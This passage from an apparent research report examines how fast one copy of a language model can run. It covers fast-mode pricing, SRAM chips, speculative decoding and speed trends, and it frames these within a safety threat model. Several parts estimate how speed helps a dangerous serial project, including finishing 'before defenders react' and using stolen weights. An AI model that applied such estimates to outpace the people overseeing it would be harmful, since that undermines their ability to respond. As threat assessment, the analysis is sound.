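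### What a faster token costs

A provider that serves fewer requests in each pass has fewer caches to read, so the pass takes less time. Suppose reading the weights takes 5 milliseconds and reading the caches for a full batch takes 15. Each customer then gets a token every 20 milliseconds, or 50 per second. With a fifth of the customers, the caches take 3 milliseconds and the pass takes 8, so each customer gets 125 tokens per second, 2.5 times as many. But the machine now spends 8 milliseconds producing a fifth as many tokens, so each token costs twice as much.

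Further speedups are a worse deal. Cutting the batch to a twentieth of its original size brings the pass down to 5.75 milliseconds, so tokens come 3.5 times as fast as at first and cost almost six times as much. Someone who paid a hundred times the original price would get 198 tokens per second, and nobody can get more than 200, because the hardware must read the weights even for a single request. When asked whether a customer could keep paying for more speed, Pope said that any given set of hardware has such a limit. He expects that a deliberately slow service wouldn't be much cheaper than normal service, since every request needs its own arithmetic and cache reads however long the customer is willing to wait.

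Anthropic's fast mode is a service tier, meaning an option to buy the same model at a different speed and price. When it launched for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, customers paid $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, six times the standard rate, for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

The premium has since shrunk. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens at standard speed. Fast mode costs twice as much, at $16 and $80, and is up to 2.5 times as fast. The price list implies that fast mode also doubles the price of the cheaper Opus 5.5.

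Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation says only that the same model runs with a faster inference configuration. Goedecke thinks this means smaller batches, because a new chip or algorithm would probably have required changes to the model, and because the launch price was about what he would expect for that much extra speed. A reader suggested that Anthropic might instead be using speculative decoding more aggressively and discarding more rejected tokens. Goedecke found that possible but wasn't persuaded. Pope also names batch size as the main effect and speculative decoding as another.

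Newer hardware has cut the cost of fast tokens more than the cost of slow ones, which may be part of why the premium for speed fell. Xie and colleagues report that Nvidia's GB300 racks deliver about 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user gets 40 tokens per second, but 100 times the throughput when each user gets 120.

Customers don't always get 2.5 times the speed. Xie and colleagues measured Opus 4.6 in fast mode at above 100 tokens per second at first and later at about 70, only 1.75 times the standard rate at the time. The gain is also mainly in writing, since Anthropic's documentation says fast mode doesn't focus on shortening the wait for the first token. An agent that reads long files and writes short commands therefore gains less than one that reasons at length.

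People still pay for extra speed. SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget in April 2026 on Opus 4.6 in fast mode, and many of its engineers refused to switch to the more capable Opus 4.7 because it didn't offer the mode. To match market data from 2024, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token to customers rises with roughly the cube of its speed. On that assumption, tokens arriving 2.5 times as fast are worth more than 15 times as much, far above either price Anthropic has charged. The assumption is crude because Erdil chose the exponent to fit the data, but it is consistent with SemiAnalysis's spending.

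Extra speed costs little for a project with a serial bottleneck, because only the sequential part needs it and the other copies could stay on the standard tier. The made-up job in the previous section contained 100 hours of sequential thinking at 50 tokens per second, which is 18 million tokens. At Fable 5.2's output prices, those tokens cost $720 at standard speed and $1,440 in fast mode. If fast mode delivered its full advantage, the extra $720 would cut the 100 hours to 40. These figures leave out input tokens, whose cost grows quickly in long agent sessions, but even several times the sum would be small for anyone able to run 1,400 copies. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, on the grounds that speed matters less there. That is sensible for a company's overnight jobs, but not for someone trying to finish before defenders react.

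### Chips that keep the model on board

The floor in these calculations comes from fetching weights from separate memory chips. Processors also have some built-in memory, called SRAM, which is far faster but takes up much more space and costs much more per byte. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of it, enough to hold only a tiny fraction of a large model's weights. Two companies have built chips around SRAM and keep the weights there permanently.

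Cerebras, an American chip maker, gets faster memory reads by building a much larger chip. Manufacturers normally print many processors on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it up. Cerebras makes a single square chip from each wafer, about 21.5 centimetres on a side. Its third-generation chip, the WSE-3, holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM and reads it at 21 petabytes per second, more than 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its memory. Llama 3 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights, which need four wafers. At 21 petabytes per second, reading them all takes about 7 microseconds, compared with 42 milliseconds on the H100. One request could get about 150,000 tokens per second if nothing else took time. Cerebras's actual speeds are in the low thousands at best, so the limit is now arithmetic and communication rather than reading weights.

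Groq (not the chatbot Grok) uses many small chips instead. Its older chips each held about 230 megabytes and read at up to 80 terabytes per second, around 24 times the H100's rate. In actual service, Erdil found Groq only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider on Nvidia hardware. This is about what the cube-root rule predicts, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its staff in December 2025, and now sells Groq chips in racks called Groq 3 LPX. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, which it reads at 150 terabytes per second, and each rack contains 256 chips. The whole rack therefore has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, less than half the memory of a single Rubin GPU.

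These machines trade memory capacity for speed. Their SRAM has to hold the caches as well as the weights, which limits the size of the model, the length of the context and the number of customers. Xie and colleagues compare 24 Cerebras CS-3 machines, each built around one wafer, with five racks of Nvidia GB300 chips that would cost the same. The wafers hold about one terabyte in total, and the racks hold about 100. Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens of context at the time, not far above the median request from a coding agent.

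Spreading a model over more wafers has limited benefit because a wafer's external connections carry only about 150 gigabytes per second, a sixth of what a single current Nvidia chip can exchange with its neighbours. Cerebras therefore gives each wafer a group of layers and sends only the intermediate results from one to the next. Each crossing delays every token, and the total delay grows with the model. To keep all the wafers busy, the provider also needs at least as many batches in progress as there are wafers, and the caches for those batches compete for the same 44 gigabytes of memory. Xie and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that Cerebras would struggle to serve large models economically, although they thought compressed caches and enough customers might change this.

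By August a frontier model was running on the wafers. OpenAI's first Cerebras service, in February, had used a smaller, less capable model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, at over 1,000 tokens per second. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's own blog, announced GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second with no loss of quality, for a select group of customers. That is more than ten times the standard speed of comparable models. Er says the approach scales smoothly with model size, while Xie and colleagues say each added wafer adds delay. Both may be right, because at 750 tokens per second each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, which is enough time for quite a few crossings between wafers. Neither source gives the cost of serving Sol this way, so the doubts raised in May about the economics remain unresolved.

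The newest machines try to get around the memory limit by dividing the work. Ordinary GPUs, which have plenty of memory, process the prompt, and SRAM chips speed up decoding. NVIDIA sells its LPX racks for this purpose as an extension of its Rubin systems, and AMD (2026) announced a similar pairing of its GPUs with Cerebras wafers in July. Chip makers have reason to combine them because, as ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference, the total output of Rubin GPUs can drop steeply when a provider raises the speed for each user, and the LPX rack takes over at those higher speeds.

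In August NVIDIA reported 3,400 tokens per second for a single request on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, with 100,000 tokens of context, and said this was four times as fast as the nearest rival. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the figure came from a private test system, while the rivals' figures came from public services with real customers. The result still shows that very fast decoding is possible with a long context, at least for a model of that size.

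Cerebras (2026) announced its next machine, the CS-4, in the same month, claiming up to twice the speed of the CS-3 and up to 30 times the speed per user of GPUs. The CS-4 puts three wafers in a rack. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) attributes the doubling to more power and a higher clock speed, at about the same cost as before. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports that each wafer still has 44 gigabytes of memory, so for now the faster wafers can't hold larger models. The SRAM cells that fill half the wafer have almost stopped shrinking with each new manufacturing process, so Cerebras can add memory only by giving up room for arithmetic or by stacking a second wafer on top, which it is exploring.

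### How much faster could it get?

The writer Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that the technology of 2025 was nowhere near the limit on inference speed. Gwern starts from a demonstration in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a small programming task in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ten ways to shorten that time and guesses that together they might cut it to about 10 milliseconds. That figure is speculative, with no experiments or calculation behind it.

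Some of the ways to increase speed involve hardware. Engineers could run chips at higher clock speeds with more extreme cooling, build chips that only run language models, or etch one model's weights permanently into the circuits. They could also retrain a model into a single network of logic gates with no separate layers, or compute with light instead of electricity.

Developers can also change the model by storing its weights at lower precision, removing the least important ones, or fusing several layers into one wide one. By Erdil's formula, halving the number of layers while keeping the same total number of weights would shorten the minimum time per token by about 37%. Other methods let the model produce fewer tokens in sequence. It can reason more tersely, reason in its internal numbers instead of words, race several short attempts in parallel, or write in a programming language so compact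 that a whole program takes only a few tokens.

Going from 1,500 milliseconds to 10 is a 150-fold speedup. Five independent improvements of about 2.7 times each would achieve it, but the improvements aren't independent. A model that already reasons in very few tokens gains less from producing each one faster, and a model with its weights etched into silicon can't be improved without making a new chip. Several of the improvements also replace the model with a smaller one that may do the task less well. Gwern proposes recovering the lost quality by running ten copies and picking the best answer, but this helps only with problems that suit independent attempts.

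Gwern doubts that anybody will need complicated programs written in milliseconds. The example is meant to show that a machine with human-level ability need not run at human speed, and that a faster adversary can beat a cleverer one in some contests, such as high-frequency trading. The 10-millisecond figure deserves little weight as a forecast. The weaker claim, that one copy could run several times faster than it did in 2025, has already come true for some models. The LPX test ran at more than twice the 1,500 tokens per second that Gwern started from, though on a model with fewer than half as many weights.

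## How does speculative decoding speed up one copy, and how much does it deliver?

Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one forward pass of the main model by having it check a drafter's guesses. The drafter can be a much smaller model or a simple text search. The method needs no new chips or changes to the model's weights, and it leaves the probability of every answer the same. It roughly doubles the speed of each copy on a machine serving few requests. The gain shrinks as the machine gets busier, and under heavy load the method can slow every request down.

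Two groups introduced speculative decoding independently. At Google, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias reported speedups of 2 to 3 times in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). At DeepMind, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues reported speedups of 2 to 2.5 times in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). The name comes from processor design, where chips start work before it is clear whether the result will be needed.

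Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that a chip leaves idle while it fetches weights for a small batch. A single request normally can't use this capacity, because each token depends on the one before it. The method guesses the next few tokens so that the machine can check them in one pass. Chen and colleagues point out that checking five tokens instead of one also adds little to other delays, since the machine still reads the request's cache only once and the exchanges between chips take about as long. When the guesses are right, one pass does the work of several, and wrong guesses waste arithmetic the chip had to spare.

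### The algorithm

Call the number of guesses γ. For any token x at a given position, let p(x) be the main model's probability and q(x) the drafter's. One round goes like this:

1. The drafter writes γ tokens, one after another.
2. The main model runs one pass over all of them. This gives its own probabilities at each of those positions and at the position after the last guess.
3. Going from left to right, the system accepts each guess x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). A token that the main model considers at least as likely as the drafter did always stays.
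4. At the first rejection, the system discards that token and everything after it, and draws a replacement. To do so it computes p − q for every token in the vocabulary, sets negative values to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If it has accepted every guess, it draws one extra token from p instead.

Each round therefore produces between 1 and γ + 1 tokens. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, generating a 38-token sentence took 9 runs of the main model instead of 38.

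### Why the output stays the same

Suppose a language has only two tokens, A and B. The main model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. The drafter is overconfident and gives A 0.9 and B 0.1.

The drafter proposes A in 90% of cases, and the system accepts it with probability 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, so an accepted A comes out in 60% of all cases. The drafter proposes B in the other 10%, and the system always accepts it, because 0.4/0.1 is more than 1. In the remaining 30% of cases, the system rejects an A and needs a replacement. The replacement is always B, because p − q is 0.3 for B and negative for A, which counts as zero. The system therefore outputs A 60% of the time and B 10% + 30% = 40% of the time, which are the main model's own probabilities.

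The same calculation works for a vocabulary of any size. A token is drafted and accepted with probability q × min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). The replacement step adds max(0, p − q), so the total is always p. This holds at every position, given the text before it, so a bad drafter wastes time but can't change the probability of any whole answer.

The extra speed therefore doesn't change what the model can do, except on tasks with a deadline. Chen and colleagues checked this on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, which solved 45.1% of a set of programming problems without speculative decoding and 47.0% with it. They attributed the difference to chance, since the two runs used random numbers differently.

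On real hardware, the output of speculative decoding matches that of ordinary decoding only up to rounding. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the method in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Answers to the same prompts sometimes differed in length with and without speculation. But they also differed without speculation when only the batch size changed, with average lengths from 674 to 737 tokens. The likely cause is small rounding differences in parallel arithmetic, which can change one token and therefore the rest of the answer.

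Some variants, such as the "lossy" one that *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) proposes, give up exactness to gain more speed. The proof of exactness doesn't cover lossy methods, so evidence about the original model's abilities doesn't automatically carry over to them.

### From tokens per pass to real speedup

Let α be the average chance that the system accepts a guess, provided it has accepted all the guesses before it. A pass always yields one token. It yields a second if the first guess survives, which has probability α, a third if the first two survive, which has probability α², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is

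1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, this is (1 − 0.328)/0.2 = 3.36 tokens.

The copy doesn't run 3.36 times as fast, because the drafter takes time as well. Let c be the time the drafter needs for one token, as a share of the main model's time for one pass. A round then takes 1 + γc passes' worth of time, and

speedup = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(1 + γc))

The table keeps α at 0.8 and varies the drafter's cost.

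| Drafter cost (c) | Speedup with 4 guesses | Best number of guesses | Speedup at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.36 | no limit | approaches 5 |
| 0.05 | 2.80 | 8 | 3.09 |
| 0.125 | 2.24 | 5 | 2.27 |
| 0.375 | 1.34 | 2 | 1.39 |

Leviathan and colleagues' drafters always took less than 0.05 times as long to run as the main model. The other two values come from Liu and colleagues, who measured about 0.125 for a 1-billion-weight drafter paired with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, and estimated 0.375 for a 0.6-billion-weight drafter paired with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. On school mathematics problems, the system accepted 81% of guesses for the Qwen model and 75% for the Llama model, but the Qwen model sped up much less.

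Even if the drafter took no time and could guess any number of tokens ahead, the speedup couldn't exceed 1/(1 − α), where α is the probability that the main model accepts a drafted token. That limit is 5 when α is 0.8, and a tenfold speedup would require an α of at least 0.9.

### Where the guesses come from

The original drafters were small language models, and in *Fast Inference* a drafter about a hundred times smaller than the main model usually worked best. In *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)*, Bozorgkhoo and Molybog (2026) measured acceptance rates between 0.52 and 0.79 across 130 pairings of 13 main models with 10 drafters. By the formula above, these rates would cap the speedup at between 2.1 and 4.7 times. Acceptance depended mostly on how good the drafter was and only weakly on the main model. They recommend a drafter about 200 times smaller than the main model, although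 the ratio they fitted for very large models, 0.0027, implies one about 370 times smaller. Both figures are only rough guides, because the calculation counts arithmetic and not time.

A drafter also has to suit the hardware. Chen and colleagues ran Chinchilla on 16 of Google's chips. An ordinary 7-billion-weight model ran slower on 16 chips than on 4, because the added exchanges between chips took more time than splitting the arithmetic saved. The group therefore trained a drafter with 4 billion weights in 8 wide layers, which needs few exchanges. It generated a token in 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 14.1 for Chinchilla.

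N-gram lookup drafts without a model by searching the existing text for the last few tokens and proposing whatever came after them there. This takes almost no compute and works well when an answer repeats its prompt, as when someone asks for a small change to a program. Leviathan and colleagues found that, in translation, even guesses from a table of which word tends to follow which were accepted about 20% of the time, enough for a 1.25-fold speedup.

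EAGLE and its successor EAGLE-3 attach a small drafting network, about one layer deep, to the main model. This network starts from the main model's internal state, so it needs far less computation than a separate language model, but developers have to train it first. In multi-token prediction, developers train drafting networks like this together with the main model. The Chinese open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next have them built in.

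The simple formula ignores that later guesses fail more often than early ones. When Liu and colleagues tested multi-token prediction on GLM-4.5-Air, the system accepted 92% of first guesses, 68% of second and 38% of third. The developers had released only the part of the model that makes the first guess, so the software had to reuse it for the other two.

### What recent tests measured

*Beneath the Tokens* (Sah, 2026) gives the cleanest measurement of one copy running alone. Sah ran Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model on a single Nvidia A10G, a modest chip with 24 gigabytes of memory, and sent it 360 requests one at a time, half of them with multi-token prediction. The model wrote about 97 tokens per second without multi-token prediction and 193 to 205 with it. Across nine prompts, the speedup ranged from 1.91 to 2.19 times.

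In Sah's measurements, rounds with two guesses yielded an average of 2.4 to 2.6 tokens out of a possible 3, but drafting and checking made each round 17% to 20% longer than an ordinary pass. Dividing the tokens per round by the relative length of a round gives an expected speedup of about 2.0 to 2.2, close to what Sah measured. The main matrix multiplication took the same 2.8 milliseconds either way, so the method helped because the chip had to perform it less often.

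Liu and colleagues ran a much wider test on Nvidia H100s, with models of 8 to 106 billion weights and tasks ranging from chat and summaries to competition mathematics. Speculative decoding beat ordinary decoding in most of their settings. On long reasoning problems, EAGLE-3 made an 8-billion-weight Qwen model 1.64 to 1.80 times as fast. N-gram lookup made it 1.50 to 1.58 times as fast, partly because long chains of reasoning often repeat the same symbols and phrases.

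They then simulated how much better the method could get. If n-gram lookup proposed only tokens that the main model would accept, the speedup on code editing with one request at a time rose from about 2.1 to 2.75 times. Choosing perfectly between n-gram lookup and EAGLE at every position gave a speedup of up to 4.9 times. Nobody can build a perfect predictor, but the gap leaves room for better software.

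Speeds on a shared machine are lower. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) tested larger models on 880 varied prompts with a batch size of 32 and three guesses per round, so a pass could yield at most four tokens.

| Main model | Drafter | Tokens per pass | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | n-gram lookup | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | separate model | 2.44 | 1.60 |
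| Llama 3.3 70B | EAGLE-3 | 2.44 | 1.90 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | n-gram lookup | 1.31 | 0.29 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | EAGLE-3 | 2.25 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek R1 | multi-token prediction | 2.55 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3 235B | separate model | 2.43 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3 235B | EAGLE-3 | 2.22 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-Next | EAGLE-3 | 2.36 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-Next | multi-token prediction | 2.81 | 1.20 |

N-gram lookup slowed both models it ran on, and it cut GPT-OSS 120B to less than a third of its normal speed. Qwen3-Next got the most tokens per pass but ran only 20% faster. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the group used different serving programs and numbers of chips for different models. The group also had the models always pick their likeliest token. With ordinary random sampling the speedups were smaller, from 1.03 to 1.75 times for everything except n-gram lookup. Predictable text helped a lot. For example, multi-token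 prediction on Qwen3-Next yielded 3.34 tokens per pass on coding and 2.09 on role-play.

*Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (Qin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PayPal's shopping assistant handled 22% to 49% more requests on the same two H100s when it used EAGLE-3 with three guesses per round. The baseline ran on different serving software, which may account for some of the difference. The paper says the formula predicts a speedup of 1.46, very close to the 1.49 measured with one request at a time. That match is a coincidence, because the paper sets α to 0.36, the share of all guessed tokens that were accepted, whereas the formula needs the chance that a guess is accepted when the ones before it have been. Accepting about 35.5% of three guesses gives 1.07 tokens per pass, or 2.07 with the one the large model adds, so the formula should have predicted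 a speedup of about 2.07 if drafting took almost no time. The measured speedup was well below that, as it is for most real systems.

### Why busy machines gain less

Rejected guesses waste arithmetic. With α = 0.8 and four guesses, the main model processes five tokens to produce 3.36 on average, which is 49% more arithmetic per token than ordinary decoding. This extra work slows the chip down unless it has arithmetic capacity to spare.

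The speedup depends on how much spare arithmetic capacity the chip has. When the H100 from the previous section runs Llama 3 70B, fetching the weights once takes as long as doing the arithmetic for about 300 tokens. With 60 requests and five tokens each, a pass handles 300 tokens and takes no longer than a pass with one token per request, so every request gets the full 3.36-fold gain, ignoring the drafter and the caches. With 300 requests, a pass handles 1,500 tokens and takes five times as long. Each request then gets 3.36 tokens in the time it used to get 5, so it runs at two thirds of its old speed. The break-even point is around 200 requests.

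Liu and colleagues saw the same decline in practice. EAGLE sped up an 8-billion-weight Llama model 1.73 times with one request and 1.21 times with 128. The speedup declined faster for systems that check a branching tree of alternative guesses. On Qwen3-8B with one request, a tree of 21 guesses gave a speedup of 1.85 times, compared with 1.65 times for a plain chain of three. At 64 requests, the tree was slower than no speculation on every task, because the model accepted under a tenth of the guesses it checked.

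In a mixture-of-experts model, checking more tokens can mean reading more weights. In the earlier example, where each token uses one expert in eight, checking five tokens for a single request means reading about 49% of the expert weights, so the pass takes longer than it would for one token. A large batch already reads nearly all the expert weights and leaves spare arithmetic capacity, so extra tokens add little time. Abramovich and colleagues expect these models to keep benefiting from speculative decoding at batch sizes where other models no longer do.

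Customers arrive at their own pace, so a provider doesn't simply choose a batch size. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, therefore measured how the method performs at nine rates of incoming requests, from one at a time to just below the server's limit. They treat the time per request, L, as a fixed cost C₁ plus a cost C₂ for each request being served at the same time. The number being served equals the arrival rate R times L, a standard result in queueing theory. Solving for L gives

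L = C₁ / (1 − R·C₂)

Speculation changes both costs. Let a be the new fixed cost as a share of the old, b the same ratio for the load-dependent cost, and r = R·C₂ the share of the ordinary server's capacity in use. Then

speedup = (1/a) × (1 + (1 − b) × r/(1 − r))

Suppose speculation halves the fixed processing time (a = 0.5) and raises the load-dependent time by 10% (b = 1.1). An idle server becomes twice as fast. The speedup falls to 1.8 at half capacity and 1.2 at 80%. At 85% it is 0.87, so requests take longer than they would without speculation. In Kong and colleagues' tests, a was always below 1, and b was usually above 1 unless the system accepted nearly every guess. The researchers set the acceptance rates artificially to cover the whole range, so the tests don't show how often real services achieve high rates.

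The best number of guesses is also lower when the server is busier. Kong and colleagues suggest that a provider could use their equations to adjust the number as traffic changes.

### Faster copies without new chips

This speedup matters for the bottleneck argument because it needs only software and can work with existing chips and unchanged weights. Erdil estimates a 25% speedup per generation of Nvidia chips, so a doubling is worth about three generations of hardware. Someone who judges a model too slow for a dangerous project from its weights and chips alone could underestimate its speed by a factor of two.

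The method also helps most under a serial bottleneck, when one copy does the sequential thinking and can have a nearly idle machine to itself. In the made-up job from earlier, doubling that copy's speed cuts the total time with 1,400 copies from about 121 hours to about 71, even if the other copies run no faster.

Speculative decoding also isn't hard to set up. vLLM is free and supports all the main kinds of drafter, n-gram lookup needs no training, and Google publishes a ready-made drafter for Gemma 4. Anyone who can run an open model can probably get a good part of the gain. It would be harder for a group that had stolen a private model's weights without its drafter, although Bozorgkhoo and Molybog got useful acceptance rates with drafters from a different model family.

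Long agent sessions are a weak point for speculative decoding. Abramovich and colleagues trained EAGLE-3 drafters on texts of up to 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, and the drafters' guesses quickly got worse once a prompt was longer than the training texts. A standard adjustment for long texts recovered much of the loss. But they tested only up to 32,000 tokens, about a third of the median context that SemiAnalysis found for coding agents. Most of Kong and colleagues' prompts and answers were no more than 1,024 tokens each.

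The doubling is also largely a one-time gain. Commercial providers very likely use speculative decoding already, as Erdil inferred from 2024 speeds and prices. A speed measured on such a service would then include most of the benefit, and doubling it to account for speculative decoding would count the same improvement twice.

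## How fast has the speed of a single copy grown?

At standard speed, the strongest models write about 50 to 80 tokens per second, not much more than a new version of GPT-4 briefly reached in late 2023. The speed of the fastest service for a top model rose in two jumps, from about 70 tokens per second in late 2025 to as many as 750 in August 2026. Less capable models have run at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second since 2024.

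The table gives tokens per second for one request. In the last column, a useful model is one at least roughly as capable as Llama 3.1 70B. A dash means there is no new figure for that date.

| Date | Strongest models, standard service | Strongest models, fastest service | Any useful model, fastest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 12 (GPT-4) | – | – |
| November 2023 | 50, later 20 (GPT-4-1106-preview) | – | – |
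| August 2024 | – | – | 450 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| October 2024 | – | – | 2,000 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| October 2025 | 73 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | – | – |
| February 2026 | 65 (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 160 (Opus 4.6, fast mode) | – |
| August 2026 | 54 (GPT-5.6 Sol), 68 (Claude Fable 5) | up to 750 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast) | 4,400 (GPT-OSS-120B) |

Three of the standard speeds are calculated from advertised speedups. Companies that sell fast service often advertise how many times faster it is than a rival or their own standard tier, and dividing the fast speed by that multiple gives the slower speed. For example, the 73 for Sonnet 4.5 is 950 divided by 13.

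### Standard service

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that GPT-4 wrote 370 words per minute in April 2023, or about 8 tokens per second. Its speed had reached about 12 tokens per second by the time the essay came out. According to a comment under the essay, GPT-4-1106-preview, a version from that November, slowed from about 50 tokens per second soon after its release to about 20 later. A cheaper OpenAI model of the same date slowed from about 100 to 50.

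Since late 2025 the leading models have stayed between about 50 and 80 tokens per second. DeepSeek's flagship open model, the Chinese DeepSeek-V4-Pro, generated 78.1 tokens per second in August 2026, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*. Standard service hardly sped up over this period even though chips improved a great deal, which Pope's account of batching would explain.

*Speed vs intelligence*, a 2026 blog post by Alderson, gives a different impression. He remembers frontier models "crawling along" at 30 to 60 tokens per second and writes that this changed faster than he expected. But the fast models he means are smaller ones that he considers good enough for daily work, at around the level of Opus 4.6. One of them, the open model GLM5.2, runs at under 30 to 129 tokens per second, depending on the provider. If his judgement of its quality is right, the abilities of Opus 4.6,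 February's best model, were available at about twice the speed within months, without any special service tier. An inability argument concerns a particular level of ability, so such a speedup can matter even while the newest models run no faster.

Alderson also gives a reason providers might not hurry to increase speed. He can't read much faster than 100 tokens per second, and he finds speeds past 200 "almost unnerving". Steinhardt expected something similar in 2023. Neither reason applies to an agent working through a long task while nobody reads along.

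### The fastest service of the strongest models

Anthropic's first fast mode, for Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026. Anthropic promised 2.5 times the standard speed, which would have been about 160 tokens per second, but SemiAnalysis measured less. Half a year later, the fast mode of Opus 4.8 ran at about 150 tokens per second, according to a comparison Er published for Cerebras.

The larger jump came on 13 August, when OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI said that until then, real-time speed had typically meant choosing a smaller or more specialised model.

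OpenAI launched Ultrafast as a limited preview for a select group of customers, including the trading firm Jane Street, and said it would widen access as capacity grew. OpenAI's developers, who had already been testing it, used it to read logs and prepare fixes during outages, and its researchers used it to gather and summarise information. OpenAI expects that researchers who used to run a batch of experiments overnight will fit several rounds into one working day.

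The public gets about 54 tokens per second from Sol, a few chosen customers get up to 750, and the developer decides what speed its staff use. A safety argument about misuse by outsiders can be based on the publicly available speed, provided nobody has stolen the weights. An argument about what a company's own agents could do internally has to be based on the company's fastest service, which it may not have announced.

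Later announcements have increased the supply of fast tokens, but have not clearly made a top closed model faster. In October, Cerebras described running Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with 3 trillion weights, across 59 wafers. Two AI-written summaries of the post in SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026) give a speed of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second. If that is right, a very large model now runs faster than Sol does on Ultrafast. Gimlet, an inference company, aims for up to 3,000 tokens per second on Cerebras machines, but *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the joint system was running only in private deployments. On 17 November, Cerebras announced that it had paired its wafers with AMD's GPUs in production. According to *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026), the pairing yields five times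 as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed per customer.

Top models also change quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best model in August, but that by early November GPT-6 Astra had overtaken it and Claude Fable 5.2 had set the record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Each new top model runs at standard speed until somebody builds a fast service for it, so this series restarts at that speed. The delay can be short. Cerebras was selling the open model Qwen3-Coder at 2,000 tokens per second ten days after its release in 2025.

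### The fastest service of any useful model

Much of the record for smaller models comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who has posted dated notes on fast services since 2024. In his *16 posts tagged "llm-performance"*, Groq ran a 70-billion-weight model at 330 tokens per second in July 2024. Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens per second in August and about 2,000 in October. Cerebras made that gain in two months without a new generation of chip, so software must account for most of it.

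For the next year and a half the top speed hardly rose, and most of the progress was in the quality of the models that ran at high speed. In February 2025 Cerebras ran Mistral Large 2, the French company Mistral's flagship, at over 1,100 tokens per second. That August it ran Qwen3-Coder, which Willison thought was probably the best open coding model of the day, at 2,000. SWE-1.5, a coding model from the software company Windsurf, reached 950 in October. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark started at 1,000 in February 2026 and reached over 1,200 within days.

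In August 2026, Cerebras claimed that its new CS-4 machine runs GPT-OSS-120B at more than 4,400 tokens per second (Nakamura, 2026, *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*).

A looser definition of "useful" would give a very different record. In February 2026 the Canadian startup Taalas ran Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens per second on a chip built for that one model. The same model had run at 1,800 tokens per second on Cerebras in August 2024, so its top speed grew about four and a half times per year. But the model dates from July 2024, and Taalas compressed its weights to 3 and 6 bits.

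The fastest model on sale is usually not the most capable. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked Mercury 2 fastest, at a measured 809 tokens per second, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 most intelligent. In a later edition, the fastest models were Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5, and the most intelligent were Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. Combining the top speed with the top intelligence score therefore does not describe any model on sale.

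### Growth rates

These records give very different growth rates depending on where one starts counting.

| Series | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models, standard | Mid-2023 (12) | August 2026 (68) | 1.7× |
| Strongest models, standard | November 2023 (50) | August 2026 (68) | 1.1× |
| Strongest models, standard | October 2025 (73) | August 2026 (68) | 0.9× |
| Strongest models, fastest | Mid-2023 (12) | August 2026 (750) | 3.7× |
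| Strongest models, fastest | February 2026 (160) | August 2026 (750) | about 20× |
| Any useful model, fastest | August 2024 (450) | August 2026 (4,400) | 3.1× |
| Any useful model, fastest | October 2024 (2,000) | August 2026 (4,400) | 1.5× |

In the last two rows, starting two months later halves the yearly rate. The standard series grows quickly only if it includes the months when OpenAI was first speeding up GPT-4.

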